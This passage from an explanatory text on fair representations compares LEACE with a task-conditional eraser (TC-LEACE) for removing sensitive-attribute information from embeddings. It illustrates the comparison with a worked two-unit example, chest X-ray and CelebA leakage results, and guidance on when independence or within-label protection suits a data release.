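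The corresponding standard for decisions is equalised odds, which requires the groups to have equal acceptance rates among people with the same Y. A perfect predictor of Y always satisfies equalised odds but violates statistical parity whenever the base rates differ. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) restates the bound on error rates and uses it to motivate another alternative to statistical parity, accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups. A perfect predictor also satisfies accuracy parity.

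### Equalising averages within each task label

He and colleagues modify LEACE to remove within-label leakage from existing codes. Their eraser, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), whitens the code as before. It then finds the direction in which the code covaries with S among people with Y = 1, and the corresponding direction among people with Y = 0. It removes both directions and reverses the whitening. This makes the smallest average squared change to the code of any affine edit that equalises the group averages within each task label.

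The data holder needs both Y and S to fit the eraser, but then applies the same fixed map to every code without knowing either. The overall group averages still differ, but only because the groups have different base rates of Y. The difference equals the gap in base rates times the difference between the average codes for Y = 1 and Y = 0.

A code with just two units, Y and S, shows how the two erasers differ. S is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the base rates are those from the lending example, 80% and 20%. The groups' averages differ by 0.6 on the first unit and by 1 on the second. LEACE leaves only one independent score, Y − 0.6S (up to a shift and a change of scale), because no other combination of the two units has the same average for both groups. TC-LEACE removes the second unit's information about S and leaves Y.

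| Person | Score left by LEACE | Score left by TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Man, Y = 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Man, Y = 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Woman, Y = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Woman, Y = 0 | 0 | 0 |

After LEACE, both groups average 0.2, but the four scores all differ, so a recipient who knows what each score means can identify everyone's gender and Y. Women also score 0.6 higher than men with the same Y.

The same shift makes Y harder to predict. Most people with Y = 1 are men and most people with Y = 0 are women, so predicting Y mostly means telling men with Y = 1 from women with Y = 0. LEACE reduces the difference between their scores from 1 to 0.4. If the codes contain any noise, a linear predictor will then often rank such a pair in the wrong order. TC-LEACE keeps the difference at 1.

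### The chest X-rays again

He and colleagues also compared the two erasers on the chest X-ray codes they had attacked after applying LEACE. To measure within-label leakage, they gave the attacker the diagnosis and computed AUROC only from pairs of X-rays with the same diagnosis.

| What the model predicts | Original code | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
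| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube among X-rays with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube among all X-rays, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

LEACE cut a linear recipient's AUROC for the diagnosis by 0.176, while TC-LEACE cut it by only 0.042. Within-label leakage was almost the same for both, so LEACE's extra loss of accuracy did not make the tube harder to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. About 73% of LEACE's loss came from pairs in which one X-ray showed a tube and the other did not, as expected from the two-unit example.

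The advantage nearly disappears if the recipient uses a neural network, which reaches an AUROC of 0.897 after LEACE and 0.903 after TC-LEACE. After LEACE, linear models can't detect the association between tube and diagnosis, but it remains in the code.

Neither eraser is a strong defence here, because an AUROC of 0.77 within a diagnosis is well above chance. TC-LEACE, like LEACE, guarantees equal averages only on its fitting data, and it had only about 100 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung to estimate one of its two directions in 768 dimensions. On the CelebA photographs, TC-LEACE helped linear recipients when the two labels were strongly associated, but the average improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

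The last row of the table could mislead an auditor. A person who knew only the diagnosis could detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.886, while the attack on LEACE's codes reached 0.804. An auditor who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the release reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis. The auditor would also rate TC-LEACE as the leakier method, because its 0.857 includes more of what the diagnosis alone reveals.

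Removing the difference in overall averages can even increase within-label leakage. He and colleagues tested an earlier method that subtracts the average difference between X-rays with and without a tube. Part of this difference comes from the collapsed lung, so the subtraction shifts the X-rays with a tube away from others with the same diagnosis. A neural-network attacker's within-label AUROC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the original codes, depending on the encoder.

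### Choosing between the two goals

A data holder who wants the code to have the same distribution in each group, across the whole population, needs independence. This suits the arrangement Zemel and colleagues had in mind, where nobody knows what the vendor will predict. Within-label protection requires the data holder to name Y in advance, and a code that reveals nothing about S beyond what one task label reveals may reveal a lot beyond what another does. Independence also protects better against an attacker who has the code but cannot learn Y.

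Independence also makes sense when the label Y is untrustworthy. Suppose Y records whom past managers promoted, and those managers favoured men. A code that keeps all the information Y carries about S would pass their preference on to the next model, and that model could still satisfy equalised odds perfectly. Part of the accuracy that the bound rules out is then agreement with a biased record, which may not be worth keeping.

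The within-label goal suits a release for one authorised task whose labels are reliable and whose base rates really differ between groups. For example, a hospital that shares codes for detecting collapsed lungs has no reason to make patients with a chest tube look as healthy as everyone else. He and colleagues similarly suggest that erasing race and sex from medical codes across the whole population would also suppress real differences in how common diseases are between groups.

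But a code that meets this goal can still reveal a lot about S when S and Y are strongly associated. Even if the code reveals nothing about S beyond what Y reveals, the distance d between the groups can be as large as the gap in base rates. That gap is 0.77 for the X-rays, so an attacker could guess with up to 88.6% balanced accuracy whether a patient had a tube. A hospital that considers this too high would have to accept less accurate diagnoses or not release the codes.

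If S and Y are independent, a code with no within-label leakage is also independent of S overall. The reverse does not always hold, as in the exclusive-or code, so the within-label goal is safer in this case.

LEOPARD, Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder are all designed for overall independence against nonlinear attackers, while TC-LEACE addresses only averages. Some methods that train an encoder from the start, including one version of MMD-B-Fair, compare whole distributions within each class of Y. For codes that already exist, He and colleagues offer no nonlinear version of their eraser. They recommend that data holders who worry about nonlinear attackers also restrict access and require data use agreements.
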